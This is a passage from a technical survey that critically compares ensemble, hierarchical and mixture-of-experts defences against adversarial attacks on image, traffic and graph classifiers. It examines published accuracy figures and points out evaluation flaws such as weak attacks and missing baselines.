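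If all 11 networks that can predict a class rank it first, the ensemble averages their outputs, and its confidence is usually high. If no class gets all its possible votes, the ensemble averages the outputs of all 21 networks. At most ten networks then rank any given class first, and the eleventh that can predict it gives it a probability of at most one half. The ensemble's confidence therefore can't exceed (10 + 0.5)/21 = 0.5, so the system can reject any input at or below that level as suspicious.

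Abbasi and Gagné tested this only on attacks generated using a separate network. On both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the ensemble had low confidence in its predictions for most of the attacked images it misclassified. On CIFAR-10, it also lost confidence on some clean images.

An attacker who knows the design needs one perturbation that makes 11 networks agree on the same wrong class. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, searched for it by minimising

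$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\sum_{j:\,t\in U_j} J\big(F_j(x'),t\big),$$

where $t$ is a randomly chosen target class, $U_j$ is the set of classes that network $F_j$ knows, and $J$ is a penalty that falls as the network moves towards $t$. The attack ignores the ten specialists that can't output $t$. It succeeded on every MNIST image they tried, with all 11 networks in agreement.

The attack had no fixed budget, so the useful measure is how much it had to change each image. The average Euclidean distance was 2.50, which He and colleagues put at 81.2% more than a single network requires. That comparison probably overstates the ensemble's advantage. The implied figure for a single network is 1.38, which matches their result for another MNIST network under what appears to be an untargeted attack, and a targeted attack like the one on the ensemble usually requires a larger change. When the target was a class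 often confused with the original, the average distance was only 1.86, even though the specialists were designed around those confusions. He and colleagues left out CIFAR-10 because the ensemble's accuracy there was too low even on clean images.

Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble*, defended the idea with new tests. On CIFAR-10, the rate of confident errors under a ten-step attack was 34.20% for the specialists, 45.78% for five ordinary networks with different random starting weights, and 93.93% for a single network. But the specialist ensemble can have up to 21 members, so part of its lead over the five networks may come simply from having more networks. It also did worse on clean CIFAR-10 images, misclassifying or wrongly rejecting 21.25% of them, compared with 18.5% for the five networks and 12.11% for the single one.

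None of these white-box attacks ran for more than ten steps. Abbasi and colleagues also used a stronger attack, of the kind He and colleagues had used, but not directly on the ensemble they were testing. They ran it on a separate ordinary network and on a second specialist ensemble, then tried the resulting images on the tested ensemble. Of 100 MNIST images made with the second ensemble, the tested ensemble misclassified 26 with high confidence.

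### Networks that each learn a binary split

An error-correcting output code assigns each class a string of bits, called a codeword, and each network learns to predict one bit. One network might separate cats, ships and trucks from the other seven classes, while another learns a different split. The ensemble predicts the class whose codeword is closest to the networks' predicted bits. If every two codewords differ in at least eight positions, the ensemble still predicts the right class when three networks are wrong.

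A hard-routed composite, by contrast, misclassifies an image if either the router or the right fine network fails. But the error correction helps only if a single perturbation can't flip many bits at once. Verma and Swami argued in 2019 that flipping many bits would be difficult, because networks that learn different splits are more diverse than networks that all learn the same task.

Their best CIFAR-10 model scored 57.4% under attack at a maximum-norm budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues cut this to less than 5%. *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (2023) explains why the original tests were misleading. The ensemble passed its bits through a chain of numerically unstable operations (tanh, logarithm and softmax), which masked the gradients.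 Tramèr and colleagues targeted the bits before those operations.

The networks in this ensemble weren't fully separate either, since groups of four shared their early layers. An attack on shared features can flip several bits at once, and the code is least able to correct errors of this kind.

Output codes can also be combined with adversarial training, which is closer to the designs that Ma and colleagues tested. *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) reports that this combination classified about 18 percentage points more attacked images correctly than adversarial training alone. That gain would be remarkable on CIFAR-10, where only 14 points separate the network of Mądry and colleagues from the best network on RobustBench trained without extra images. However, the result predates the work of Tramèr and colleagues and comes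 from standard attacks, the kind of test that had overestimated the earlier code's robustness by more than 50 points. The defence needs to be tested with an attack on the individual bits before the result counts as evidence for composition. More recently, *Contrastive ECOC* (2025) proposes learning the codes themselves as a defence.

### Properties that an attacker cannot easily change

Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness*, divide the classes by what they call invariances. These are properties such as the octagonal shape of a stop sign, which an attacker arguably can't change without making a different object. Their classifier first determines the property, then passes the input to a fine network that chooses only among the classes that share it. This is hard routing between disjoint groups. By their analysis, the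 combined classifier's guarantee is the minimum of its parts' guarantees, although they describe it as "more robust than the sum of its parts".

Chandrasekaran and colleagues ran their most direct test of composition on CIFAR-10. Based on the errors of an adversarially trained network, they split the classes into animals and vehicles, the same groups that Ma and colleagues later used. They trained a coarse network and two fine networks, each with 34 layers, using a faster version of adversarial training. A 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255 targeted the coarse network first and then, for images on which that failed, the fine networks, which is a sound way to test hard routing.

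| CIFAR-10 classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Flat network, Chandrasekaran and colleagues | 83.68% | 38.77% |
| Flat network, published result for the same training method | 83.99% | 44.72% |
| Composite, Chandrasekaran and colleagues | 85.37% | 45.46% |
| Flat ResNet34, Ma and colleagues | 84.31% | 47.65% |
| HAR composite, Ma and colleagues | 79.80% | 43.82% |

The composite of Chandrasekaran and colleagues beats their own flat network by 6.69 points under attack and 1.69 points on clean images. Its lead under attack shrinks to 0.74 points against the published result for the same training method, and the flat network of Ma and colleagues does better than either team's composite. Under attack, the two composites are within two points of each other, but the two flat networks are nearly nine points apart. The teams therefore reached opposite conclusions about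 the same split mostly because Chandrasekaran and colleagues had a much weaker flat network. Their composite also contains three networks, each the size of the one network in their baseline.

Under attack, the coarse network was right on 84.25% of images, the animal network on 40.78% and the vehicle network on 69.04%. The fine networks average 52.1% over the whole test set, so if the coarse and fine networks failed independently, the composite would be right on 43.9% of images. Its measured accuracy of 45.46% is plausible and means that the coarse and fine networks fail on the same images slightly more often than they would by chance.

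The composite's clean accuracy of 85.37% is harder to explain. To reach it, the correct fine network would also have to misclassify about 87% of the images that the coarse network misroutes. If the two networks failed independently, the composite's accuracy would be 82.9%, which is below the flat network's.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also report 59.11% for an attacker who can attack only one of the three networks and chooses the animal network. This attacker does not alter the vehicle images, which make up 40% of the test set, so the figure is not comparable with the flat network's 38.77%, which comes from attacks on all the images.

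On MNIST, a clustering algorithm split the digits into two groups, one with 0, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8 and the other with 1, 4, 7 and 9. The composite was less accurate than the flat network, both under attack (84.72% compared with 87.13%) and on clean images (97.51% compared with 98.79%). However, an appendix lists the flat network's accuracy under attack as only 82.35%, which would make the composite more accurate under attack.

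### When the coarse network has its own sensor

Road signs are the main application. Chandrasekaran and colleagues took 43 kinds of German sign and grouped them by shape, which a coarse network reads from LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distance. The fine networks work on camera images and use randomized smoothing, a method that classifies many copies of an image with added Gaussian noise and takes the most common answer. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ a lower bound on the probability of the most common class and $p_B$ an upper bound on that of the runner-up. The prediction is then safe from any change up to a Euclidean distance of

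$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

Knowing the shape can raise the safe distance $R$ by ruling out the runner-up. Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$, the top class has a probability of 0.70, the runner-up has 0.25 but a different shape, and the most likely other class of the same shape as the top class has 0.03. Ruling out the runner-up doubles $R$ from 0.30 to 0.60.

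Chandrasekaran and colleagues first tried training separate fine networks, but retraining on one group's signs reduced the safe distance for many individual images. For these experiments, they instead took the flat network and removed the outputs for signs of other shapes. The composite's fine networks are therefore no better at their task than the flat network would be if given the sign's shape, and any gain comes from knowing the shape.

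With $\sigma = 0.25$, certified accuracy rose from 77.74% to 79.25% on circular signs and from 71.60% to 76.45% on triangular signs. With $\sigma = 1$, it rose from 31.69% to 35.47% on circular signs and from 20.41% to 32.78% on triangular signs. The average safe distance hardly changed. For example, it went from 1.083 to 1.090 for circular signs at the lowest noise level. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report in a footnote that certified accuracy over all the signs was "comparable" for the two designs.

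The whole certified gain depends on assuming that nobody attacks the shape reading. The certificates cover only changes to camera pixels, and the LiDAR network has no certificate, so the complete system would have no guarantee if an attacker could alter the LiDAR input. The assumption is reasonable for some attacks. In physical tests, stickers on a sign left the LiDAR measurements unchanged, and the coarse network identified the shape correctly 98.01% of the time.

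Chandrasekaran and colleagues also attacked a LiDAR shape classifier directly and succeeded on 98% of triangles and 91% of circles. They estimate that these attacks would shift points on the sign by roughly one to three centimetres, and exclude them because people could notice such changes. They did not try a joint attack on the camera and the LiDAR. Comparing the hierarchy with a flat network that also received the LiDAR data would show whether the hierarchy helps beyond what the second sensor contributes.

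The assumption is much harder to defend when the coarse and fine networks receive the same pixels. On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.5$, removing the other group's classes and retraining with smoothing raised certified accuracy from 61.82% to 67.05% on animals and from 79.58% to 85.85% on vehicles. The coarse network was adversarially trained but had no certificate, so these figures hold only if it picks the right group throughout the certified region.

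A final experiment used recordings of 1,172 speakers, with gender as the coarse class. At $\sigma = 0.025$, the average safe distance for female speakers appears to double, from 0.1233 to 0.2554. But the second figure is about ten times $\sigma$, and with two competing classes the formula gives such a distance only if the runner-up's probability is about $10^{-24}$. No feasible number of noisy samples could establish a probability that small, so the speaker results probably contain an error or an unstated change of scale.

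### Network traffic

Attackers face different limits when the input is network traffic, because the modified traffic must still carry out the attack. McCarthy, Ghadafi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against adversarial machine learning attacks using hierarchical learning*, studied a classifier with 25 classes, one for harmless traffic and 24 for attacks, such as denial of service, or failed attempts at them. Its inputs are statistics such as the duration of a connection and the number of packets per second.

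They used the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which changes a small number of influential features. They limited it to 2% of the features, with a step of 0.05, and compared the results with the original data. The altered values stayed within the normal range, which they took as a sign that the malicious traffic would still function, but they did not rebuild the traffic to check. They also did not require related statistics to remain consistent with one another, so some of the altered inputs may describe traffic that can't exist.

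McCarthy and colleagues built seven two-level hierarchies of classes. One followed the dataset's files, one came from their expert knowledge, and clustering algorithms produced the other five. A classifier at the top chose the group and another chose the class within it. Neither level used adversarial training. Under attack, the average F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases found, rose from 0.33 for the flat classifier to 0.61 for the hierarchies. Scores on unmodified traffic also rose slightly. All seven hierarchies helped, but one that put most classes in a single large group helped less.

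In this experiment, McCarthy and colleagues generated every altered input against a separate flat network, then transferred it to the hierarchies and the flat target. The hierarchies may have done better simply because they resemble that separate network less than the flat target does. Testing a second flat classifier with a different structure would have checked this, as would attacking the hierarchy directly.

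The scores may not be directly comparable, because McCarthy and colleagues evaluated the hierarchies with a hierarchical F1 score, which in its usual form gives partial credit for predicting the right group, and the flat classifier with an ordinary F1 score. The experiment is some evidence that a hierarchy hinders transferred attacks, but it doesn't measure robustness to an attacker who knows the design.

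### Keeping one network and using the hierarchy in training

The coarse-to-fine training of Jeanneret and colleagues, which improved a fast form of adversarial training on 1,010 species, also works with TRADES. These are their results on the validation images, with a 50-step PGD attack:

| Budget | Clean, TRADES | Clean, with hierarchy | PGD, TRADES | PGD, with hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 23.90% | 29.23% | 11.06% | 13.20% |
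| 6/255 | 21.26% | 27.91% | 7.04% | 9.05% |
| 8/255 | 19.94% | 29.84% | 4.01% | 4.47% |

Clean and robust accuracy both rose at every budget, with the same ResNet-18 and no extra computation at test time. The wrong answers also became less severe. The results at 4/255 and 6/255, where robustness rose by about two points, are better evidence than the result at 8/255, where clean accuracy rose by nearly ten points but robustness by only 0.46. The network trained at 8/255 was also more accurate on clean images than those trained at smaller budgets, which is the opposite of the usual pattern. Jeanneret and colleagues suspect that their search for training settings was too coarse.

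In their other experiments with the faster training method at 4/255, ordinary training gave 29.64% clean accuracy and 11.07% under PGD. Training from broad groups to narrow ones, with new output weights at each level, gave 34.02% and 11.90%. Copying each group's weights to its subgroups added only 0.09 points to clean accuracy and 0.25 points to accuracy under PGD, so most of the gain came from the order of training.

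The training schedule also mattered. When every level got equal time, the network had too little time left to learn the individual species, and its accuracy fell to 26.39% on clean images and 10.52% under PGD, both lower than with ordinary training.

The attacks included a version of AutoAttack modified to push images into a different broad group. Accuracy under this attack rose from 4.97% to 7.08% at 8/255 with the faster training method, so the gain is not limited to PGD attacks. The two approaches have not been compared directly, because Jeanneret and colleagues did not train a composite on the same data and the HAR network was never tested on a hierarchy this deep.

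Another option is to give a single network extra outputs for groups of classes. Alkhouri, Bak and colleagues, in *On the Coarse Robustness of Classifiers*, added three such outputs to a small CIFAR-10 network, which added only 384 parameters to its 1.2 million. They trained it on clean images, with half of the target probability on the class and half on the group. When the groups were animals, road vehicles, and ships with aeroplanes, the average Euclidean change needed to move an image to another group rose from 0.216 to 0.396. With arbitrary groups, it rose only from 0.171 to 0.241.

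Part of this increase comes from a stricter definition of a successful attack, which must change both the class and group outputs of the new network but only the class output of the original. Alkhouri and colleagues also offer a proof that the extra outputs always help on average, but it assumes the two networks give the same class scores, although they were trained differently. Like the early ensembles, the networks in this experiment were not adversarially trained, so the results can't show whether group outputs would improve the robustness of a network that is already robust.

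## Experiments with experts trained against different attacks

A composite can also divide attacks, instead of classes, among its experts. Each expert learns every class but trains against a different kind of perturbation, and a router weights the experts for each image.

In published tests, mixtures of this kind kept more clean accuracy than single networks trained on several attacks at once, but their lead in robustness is smaller and less certain. The tests did not compare the mixtures with a plain average of several adversarially trained networks, which is an important control. In one experiment, averaging two to sixteen networks added 2.5 to 4.6 points of robust accuracy without any router.

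### Robustness to several kinds of perturbation

A network trained against one kind of perturbation may have little protection against another. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports that training against elastic deformations, which warp an image slightly, transferred poorly to other perturbations and sometimes made a network less robust to them.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, describe two ways to score a classifier $f$ against several sets of allowed perturbations $S_1, \dots, S_n$. One is to average its error over the sets. The other, which they consider more relevant to security, lets the attacker pick the worst perturbation from any set for each image:

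$$\mathcal{R}^{\max}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{r \,\in\, S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_n} L(f(x+r), y)\Big].$$

A classifier that gets 50% of images right under one attack and 45% under another could have a union accuracy anywhere from 0% to 45%, depending on how much the two sets of failures overlap.

Tramèr and Boneh also define mutually exclusive perturbations, pairs of perturbation types on which no model does better than chance on average. A mixture of specialists is itself a model, so no router can resolve such a conflict. Specialists can help only when the conflict comes from a single network's limited size or from how it was trained.

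A single network can also be trained on several attacks. The usual baselines are two methods by Tramèr and Boneh: MAX, which trains on the most harmful perturbation for each image, and AVG, which trains on all of them. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) introduced MSD, which merges the attacks into one. At each PGD step, MSD computes the steepest step for each norm and takes the one that raises the loss most. On CIFAR-10 it reached 47.0% accuracy against the union of three norms, compared with 40.6% for earlier methods. The budgets were 0.03 in the maximum norm, 0.5 in the Euclidean norm and 12 for the sum of all absolute changes.

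### Mixture of Robust Experts

*Mixture of Robust Experts (MoRE)* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) starts with separately trained ResNet-18 experts. One is trained on clean images. Others are trained against Euclidean perturbations with budgets of 0.5 and 1.0, or maximum-norm perturbations with budgets of 6/255 and 8/255. The rest are trained on images with artificial fog or snow. The router is another ResNet-18 with one output per expert, and a softmax turns these outputs into weights for soft routing.

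Xu and colleagues then freeze all but the last layer of each expert and train these last layers together with the router. During this stage, they attack the whole mixture with PGD, alternating between perturbation types. The experts' features therefore come from separate training, but joint training determines how the mixture uses them.

The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10. The weather columns are blank for classifiers that Xu and colleagues compared only on the two norms.

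| Classifier | Clean | PGD, Euclidean 1.0 | PGD, maximum norm 8/255 | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean expert | 95.25% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 40.34% | 32.07% |
| Euclidean expert | 80.73% | 47.97% | 39.29% | 20.88% | 30.55% |
| Maximum-norm expert | 81.28% | 35.57% | 48.01% | 16.83% | 34.44% |
| Fog expert | 87.57% | 0.15% | 0.17% | 88.44% | 48.56% |
| Snow expert | 80.84% | 0.30% | 0.28% | 61.51% | 82.69% |
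| MAX | 69.96% | 44.13% | 42.43% | | |
| AVG | 71.87% | 43.21% | 40.30% | | |
| MSD | 76.21% | 43.92% | 42.83% | | |
| MoRE | 81.75% | 48.75% | 41.95% | | |
| MAX, with weather | 69.88% | 37.85% | 37.40% | 60.75% | 53.04% |
| AVG, with weather | 66.20% | 33.59% | 31.04% | 59.43% | 49.60% |
| MoRE, with weather | 83.12% | 47.03% | 40.86% | 65.21% | 61.97% |

Compared with MSD, the mixture is 5.5 points more accurate on clean images and 4.8 points more accurate under the Euclidean attack, but 0.9 points less accurate under the maximum-norm attack. Under that attack, it is also 6.1 points less accurate than its own maximum-norm expert, so the mixture does not make full use of that expert where the expert is strongest.

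The mixture beats the Euclidean expert, a single ResNet-18, by only 1.0 point on clean images, 0.8 under the Euclidean attack and 2.7 under the maximum-norm attack. The expert alone beats MAX, AVG and MSD on clean images and under the Euclidean attack, but trails them by 1.0 to 3.5 points under the maximum-norm attack.

The baselines may also be weaker than they could be. The MSD network of Maini, Wong and Kolter withstood attacks in all three norms on 47.0% of images, while the MSD network in this comparison reached only 42.83% against the maximum norm alone, with nearly the same budget for that norm. This may be because Xu and colleagues used a Euclidean budget twice as large.

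Xu and colleagues do not report union accuracy, which can't exceed a classifier's lowest score under any single attack. Across all their tests on the two norms, that lowest score was 42.43% for MAX, 41.95% for the mixture and 41.11% for MSD. These scores are too close to show that the mixture would do best against an attacker who can choose the norm.

The case for the mixture is stronger when the perturbations include weather. It then beats MAX by 13.2 points on clean images, 9.2 under the Euclidean PGD attack, 3.5 under the maximum-norm one, 4.5 in fog and 8.9 in snow. Adding fog and snow to the training made the single networks less robust to PGD, whereas the mixture lost less than two points. But the mixture is 23 points worse in fog than its fog expert and 21 points worse in snow than its snow expert, so Xu and colleagues' description of its performance as similar to that of the specialists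 is not true for weather.

With one expert for each listed setting, the full mixture has nine experts and a router, or ten ResNet-18s. Xu and colleagues did not compare it with a single network of that size or with an average of the same experts. In addition to PGD, they used DeepFool, another gradient-based attack, and RayS, which uses only the predicted labels, but they did not run AutoAttack.

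### Identifying the perturbation first

Maini and colleagues also proposed a two-stage classifier, which first identifies the type of perturbation and then passes the image to the network trained against that type. This is hard routing between experts that can each predict every class.

Suppose a first stage chose between Xu and colleagues' Euclidean and maximum-norm experts. If it always identified the attack type correctly, the combined classifier would be right on about 48% of images under either attack. If it always chose the wrong expert, accuracy would be 35.57% under the Euclidean attack and 39.29% under the maximum-norm attack. These figures come from attacks on one expert at a time, so an attacker who also targeted the first stage could do better.

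Some perturbations are small enough to fit both experts' training budgets, so they have no single correct type and either expert should handle them well. To exploit the first stage, the attacker needs a perturbation that lies outside the chosen expert's training budget but still looks to the first stage like the type that expert handles. Only experiments can show how often such perturbations exist, and the attack has to search for them through both stages together.

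*Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) tested a video classifier that uses mostly the same weights for every input but has separate normalisation layers as the expert for each input type. When the experimenters avoided the routing problem by choosing the correct layers by hand, the classifier had the second-highest accuracy on each of the five input types, usually close to the best. It was also much more accurate against the union of attacks than networks trained on one attack. This supports specialisation when the type is known, but a real router has to infer the type from an input that the attacker controls.

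### Divided We Fall

*Divided We Fall* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2025) assigns experts by attack algorithm rather than by norm. Its mixture has nine ResNet-18 experts: one trained on clean images, four on FGSM images and four on PGD images. All the perturbations use the maximum norm. The FGSM experts train with random budgets from 0.01 to 0.09, and the PGD experts train with attacks of 10 to 50 steps at 8/255. The four experts in each group are trained the same way except for their random initial weights, the order of the data and the random attack settings.

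The nine experts train separately for 150 epochs, then together with the router for another 100 epochs on clean, FGSM and PGD versions of each batch. The router is a small fully connected network, and every expert contributes to every prediction. Joint training changes all the experts' weights, so the final result does not measure how well separately trained experts combine.

These are the CIFAR-10 results. The PGD attack runs for 100 steps with three restarts. AdvMoE, the mixture from *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks*, has a router in each layer. Synergy-of-Experts is another composite, described below.

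| Classifier | Clean | FGSM, budget 0.03 | PGD, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 92.35% | 40.97% | 37.07% |
| ResNet-18, FGSM training | 89.22% | 48.37% | 58.00% |
| ResNet-18, PGD training | 87.99% | 41.46% | 58.05% |
| AdvMoE | 88.27% | 40.88% | 42.47% |
| Synergy-of-Experts | 81.69% | 60.27% | 62.03% |
| Divided We Fall | 91.19% | 74.76% | 64.20% |

The mixture is more accurate than the PGD-trained ResNet-18 by 6.2 points under PGD and 3.2 points on clean images. At face value, its 64.20% would also beat the best RobustBench network trained without extra images, which scores about 58% under AutoAttack.

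But the PGD attack clearly did not work properly. It left an undefended ResNet-18 with 37.07% accuracy, while an attack with the same budget reduced Xu and colleagues' clean expert to 0.00%. More steps made almost no difference; the undefended network scored 37.72% after ten.

The FGSM column is further evidence of a fault. A budget of 0.03 is slightly smaller than 8/255, so a good attack at 8/255 should succeed on every image where FGSM succeeds at 0.03. The PGD-trained network can therefore be robust on at most 41.46% of images, not 58.05%. A single FGSM step also reduced accuracy more than 100 PGD steps did on the other three defended baselines. Using the lower of the two scores for each network would widen the mixture's lead, but an attack that fails against an undefended network can't show that the mixture is robust.

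Results on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, are also erratic. AdvMoE's accuracy fell from 42.68% after 50 PGD steps to about 8% after 100, while every other classifier lost less than half a point. Meymani and Razavi-Far argue that gradient masking is unlikely because accuracy falls as attacks get stronger and because they attacked the whole mixture. Neither point explains how an undefended network was still 37% accurate under attack.

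They did not run AutoAttack, and they left the full ablation study, which would remove each component in turn, to future work. They tested only the complete system, which combines soft routing, separate pretraining and joint training. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the router from the effect of having nine networks.

The baselines used less compute than the mixture. Training the mixture took about 240 GPU-hours, and Meymani and Razavi-Far say that single networks finished substantially faster. During joint training, PGD takes an average of 30 steps through nine networks, which is about 27 times as much attack computation per image as ten steps through one. The ResNet-18s also never trained on attack budgets above 8/255, which gives the mixture an advantage in FGSM tests with budgets up to 0.09. The mixture's scores are averages over five runs, while the other defences'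 scores come from one run each.

### Letting the most confident network answer

*Synergy-of-Experts* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) divides the attacked images among its networks during training, rather than assigning each network an attack in advance. Each network has a second output that estimates how much probability it has given to the true class. At test time, the method uses the answer from the network with the highest estimate.

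Cui and colleagues argue that if only one of three networks classifies an attacked image correctly, a majority vote can get it wrong, whereas choosing that network would get it right. They prove that choosing the network with the lowest loss on each image is never less accurate than voting, but this choice requires the true label. A real selector, which doesn't have the label, can do worse than a vote, for example when two networks are right and the third is wrong but more confident.

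Training has two phases. In the first, PGD attacks each network separately, and every network $j$ computes its loss $\ell_j$ on the attacked image. Training then minimises

$$-\sigma \ln \sum_j \exp(-\ell_j/\sigma),$$

a smooth version of the smallest loss. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and losses of 0.5 and 2.0, the network with the lower loss receives about 95% of the weight in the update. Each network thus concentrates on attacked images it can already handle fairly well. In the second phase, PGD attacks whichever network is currently the most confident, which can change from step to step. This finds images that fool the composite even though they are not the worst ones for any single network.

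Cui and colleagues compared Synergy-of-Experts with other ensembles of ResNet-20s, using 50 PGD steps and 1,000 test images. At a budget of 0.03, it scored 47.8%, and 45.6% under an adaptive attack that also targeted the confidence estimate. DVERGE, which trains each network on the others' weaknesses, scored 41.1%. ADP, which rewards networks for disagreeing about the wrong classes, scored 40.8%, and MoRE scored 37.8%. Clean accuracy was 80.2% for Synergy-of-Experts, 79.7% for DVERGE, 85.4% for ADP and 82.0% for MoRE. Synergy-of-Experts was thus more robust than ADP but 5.2 points less accurate on clean images. The comparison did not include a single network or a plain average.

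AutoAttack reverses the ranking. In *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, Deng and Mu (2023) tested ensembles of eight ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255 and averaged the results over five runs. They combined each ensemble's outputs in two ways: by averaging the probabilities, and by taking the highest probability any network gave each class, which lets the most confident network decide.

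| Ensemble | Clean, average | PGD, average | AutoAttack, average | PGD, highest | AutoAttack, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synergy-of-Experts | 82.19% | 38.54% | 32.68% | 32.51% | 18.37% |
| ADP | 82.14% | 39.63% | 35.53% | 36.62% | 27.72% |
| GAL | 80.85% | 41.72% | 36.76% | 31.95% | 9.26% |
| CLDL | 84.15% | 45.32% | 37.04% | 39.34% | 15.30% |
| DVERGE | 85.12% | 41.39% | 39.20% | 41.13% | 35.15% |

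Averaging was more robust than taking the highest probability for every ensemble in the table, including GAL and CLDL, two other methods that encourage the networks to differ. Synergy-of-Experts scored 5.9 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD when Deng and Mu averaged its outputs, and 14.1 points lower when they used only the most confident network's output. The "highest" column does not exactly test the selection rule of Cui and colleagues, which uses a separately trained confidence estimate. But the large drops suggest that PGD overestimates robustness most when the answer depends on one network at a time.

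Specialisation may still help during training. Deng and Mu's method, iGAT, attacks the whole ensemble and distributes the resulting images among its members. Each image is more likely to go to a network that already gives its true class a high probability. With eight networks, the one giving the highest probability receives the image about half the time. Applied to ADP, with an extra penalty on the worst mistakes, iGAT raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 35.53% to 40.36% and clean accuracy from 82.14% to 84.96%.

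They also varied the distribution rule and measured accuracy under PGD. Favouring the best network, by choosing it about half the time, gave 46.25%, while always choosing it gave 44.21%. Random distribution gave 42.60%, and favouring the worst network gave 41.31%.

### Routers that miss the robust experts

A mixture gains little from robust experts if the router doesn't select them. In *Backdoor or Manipulation?*, Feng, Ma and Dai (2025) measured how often this happens in mixtures that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. Each expert classifies a node using the features of that node and its neighbours, so an attacker can cause errors by adding nodes or changing links.

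One experiment trained a standard mixture of 48 experts and tested it under three kinds of attack. One was a backdoor attack, which plants a pattern in the training data so that the same pattern later triggers a chosen answer. Around 20% of the experts were robust to it, meaning that it succeeded against them less than 20% of the time. Yet the router sent fewer than 20% of attacked nodes to these experts, about the same as random routing would.

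Feng and colleagues changed both the experts and the router. A penalty on similarity pushes the experts to rely on different neighbours, so changing one neighbour affects fewer of them. Feng and colleagues also flag nodes on which the experts disagree unusually strongly, and train the router on those nodes towards the average of all the experts' predictions. This makes the router less likely to follow the fooled majority.

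On a large citation graph, the backdoor attack UGBA succeeded 99.60% of the time against an ordinary graph network and 0.03% of the time against the new mixture. The mixture was also slightly more accurate on clean nodes, at 63.38% compared with 62.47%. The gains were smaller when the attacker changed 10% of the links. The mixture's accuracy on that graph was 39.94%, compared with 34.52% for the ordinary network and 37.64% for the best existing defence.

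More experts helped against another backdoor attack, whose success rate exceeded 25% with 12 experts on three of the datasets and fell almost to zero with 48. But Feng and colleagues always activated one-sixth of the experts, so the number combined for each node also rose, from two to eight. Some of the benefit may come from averaging more experts' outputs.

The experiments used existing attacks that were not designed for this mixture. An attacker who knew about the disagreement test could try to make the experts err in the same way, so that no node stood out. The results also do not transfer directly to image classifiers, because most of the attacks alter the training data rather than perturb a test image within a budget. They do show that adding robust experts does not ensure that an ordinary router will use them.

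Han, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the "Immunity" of Mixture-of-Experts Networks for Adversarial Defense*, randomly switch the router's weights at test time. Their experts differ because a training penalty makes them rely on different parts of the image, not because they specialise in different attacks.

### What plain averaging achieves

Averaging has a simple theoretical advantage. For a convex loss, the loss of an average prediction is at most the average of the individual losses. The attacker must also use the same perturbation $\delta$ against every network. For $K$ networks $f_1, \dots, f_K$,

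$$\max_\delta L\Big(\frac1K\sum_i f_i(x+\delta),y\Big) \;\le\; \max_\delta \frac1K\sum_i L\big(f_i(x+\delta),y\big) \;\le\; \frac1K\sum_i \max_\delta L\big(f_i(x+\delta),y\big).$$

The worst-case loss of the average is therefore no higher than the average of the networks' own worst-case losses. This bound on the loss does not guarantee higher accuracy.

Saligrama and Leclerc (2020), in *Revisiting Ensembles in an Adversarial Context*, measured how averaging the outputs of adversarially trained networks affects accuracy. They trained ResNet-18s separately on CIFAR-10 from different random initial weights, each on the full task, and used no router. The attack was PGD with a Euclidean budget of 0.5.

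| Networks averaged | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.73% | 88.30% |
| 2 | 71.19% | 88.92% |
| 4 | 72.53% | 89.07% |
| 8 | 73.08% | 89.36% |
| 16 | 73.37% | 89.18% |

Combining two networks raised robust accuracy by 2.5 points and combining eight raised it by 4.4, while clean accuracy rose by 0.6 and 1.1 points, respectively. Going from eight networks to sixteen added only 0.3 points of robust accuracy.

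Averaging can also improve clean accuracy at equal robustness. Eight networks trained with a smaller budget of 0.22 had 68.79% robust accuracy at the full budget of 0.5, the same as one network trained at 0.5. Their clean accuracy was 93.95%, which is 5.7 points higher. These results come from the best configurations from five runs, and Saligrama and Leclerc did not use AutoAttack.

Gains of this size would account for much of the improvement reported for the mixtures. Divided We Fall beat a single PGD-trained network by 6.2 points. If averaging nine networks added about 4.4 points there too, only 1.8 would be attributable to the router, the specialisation and the joint training. MoRE improved on its Euclidean expert by 0.8 points under the Euclidean attack, less than the 2.5 that Saligrama and Leclerc gained by averaging two similar networks. These comparisons are rough because the norms,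 budgets and attacks differ. A direct test would compare the mixture with an average of several copies of the best expert, attacking both in the same way.

Nobody has published enough about Synergy-of-Experts to estimate its gain in robust accuracy, even roughly. Deng and Mu compared it with other specially trained ensembles, but not with an average of independently trained networks. They also proved that two networks can beat one on pairs of similar images from different classes. If $p$ is the probability that a network confidently classifies one image of a pair but mistakes the other for the same class, the error is $1-p+\tfrac12p^2$ for one network and $1-3p^2+3p^3-\tfrac34p^4$ for two. At $p = 0.5$, the error falls from 62.5% to 57.8%. The theorem can't predict the gain in robust accuracy because it covers only simple fully connected networks and doesn't account for an attacker who searches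 for the worst perturbation.

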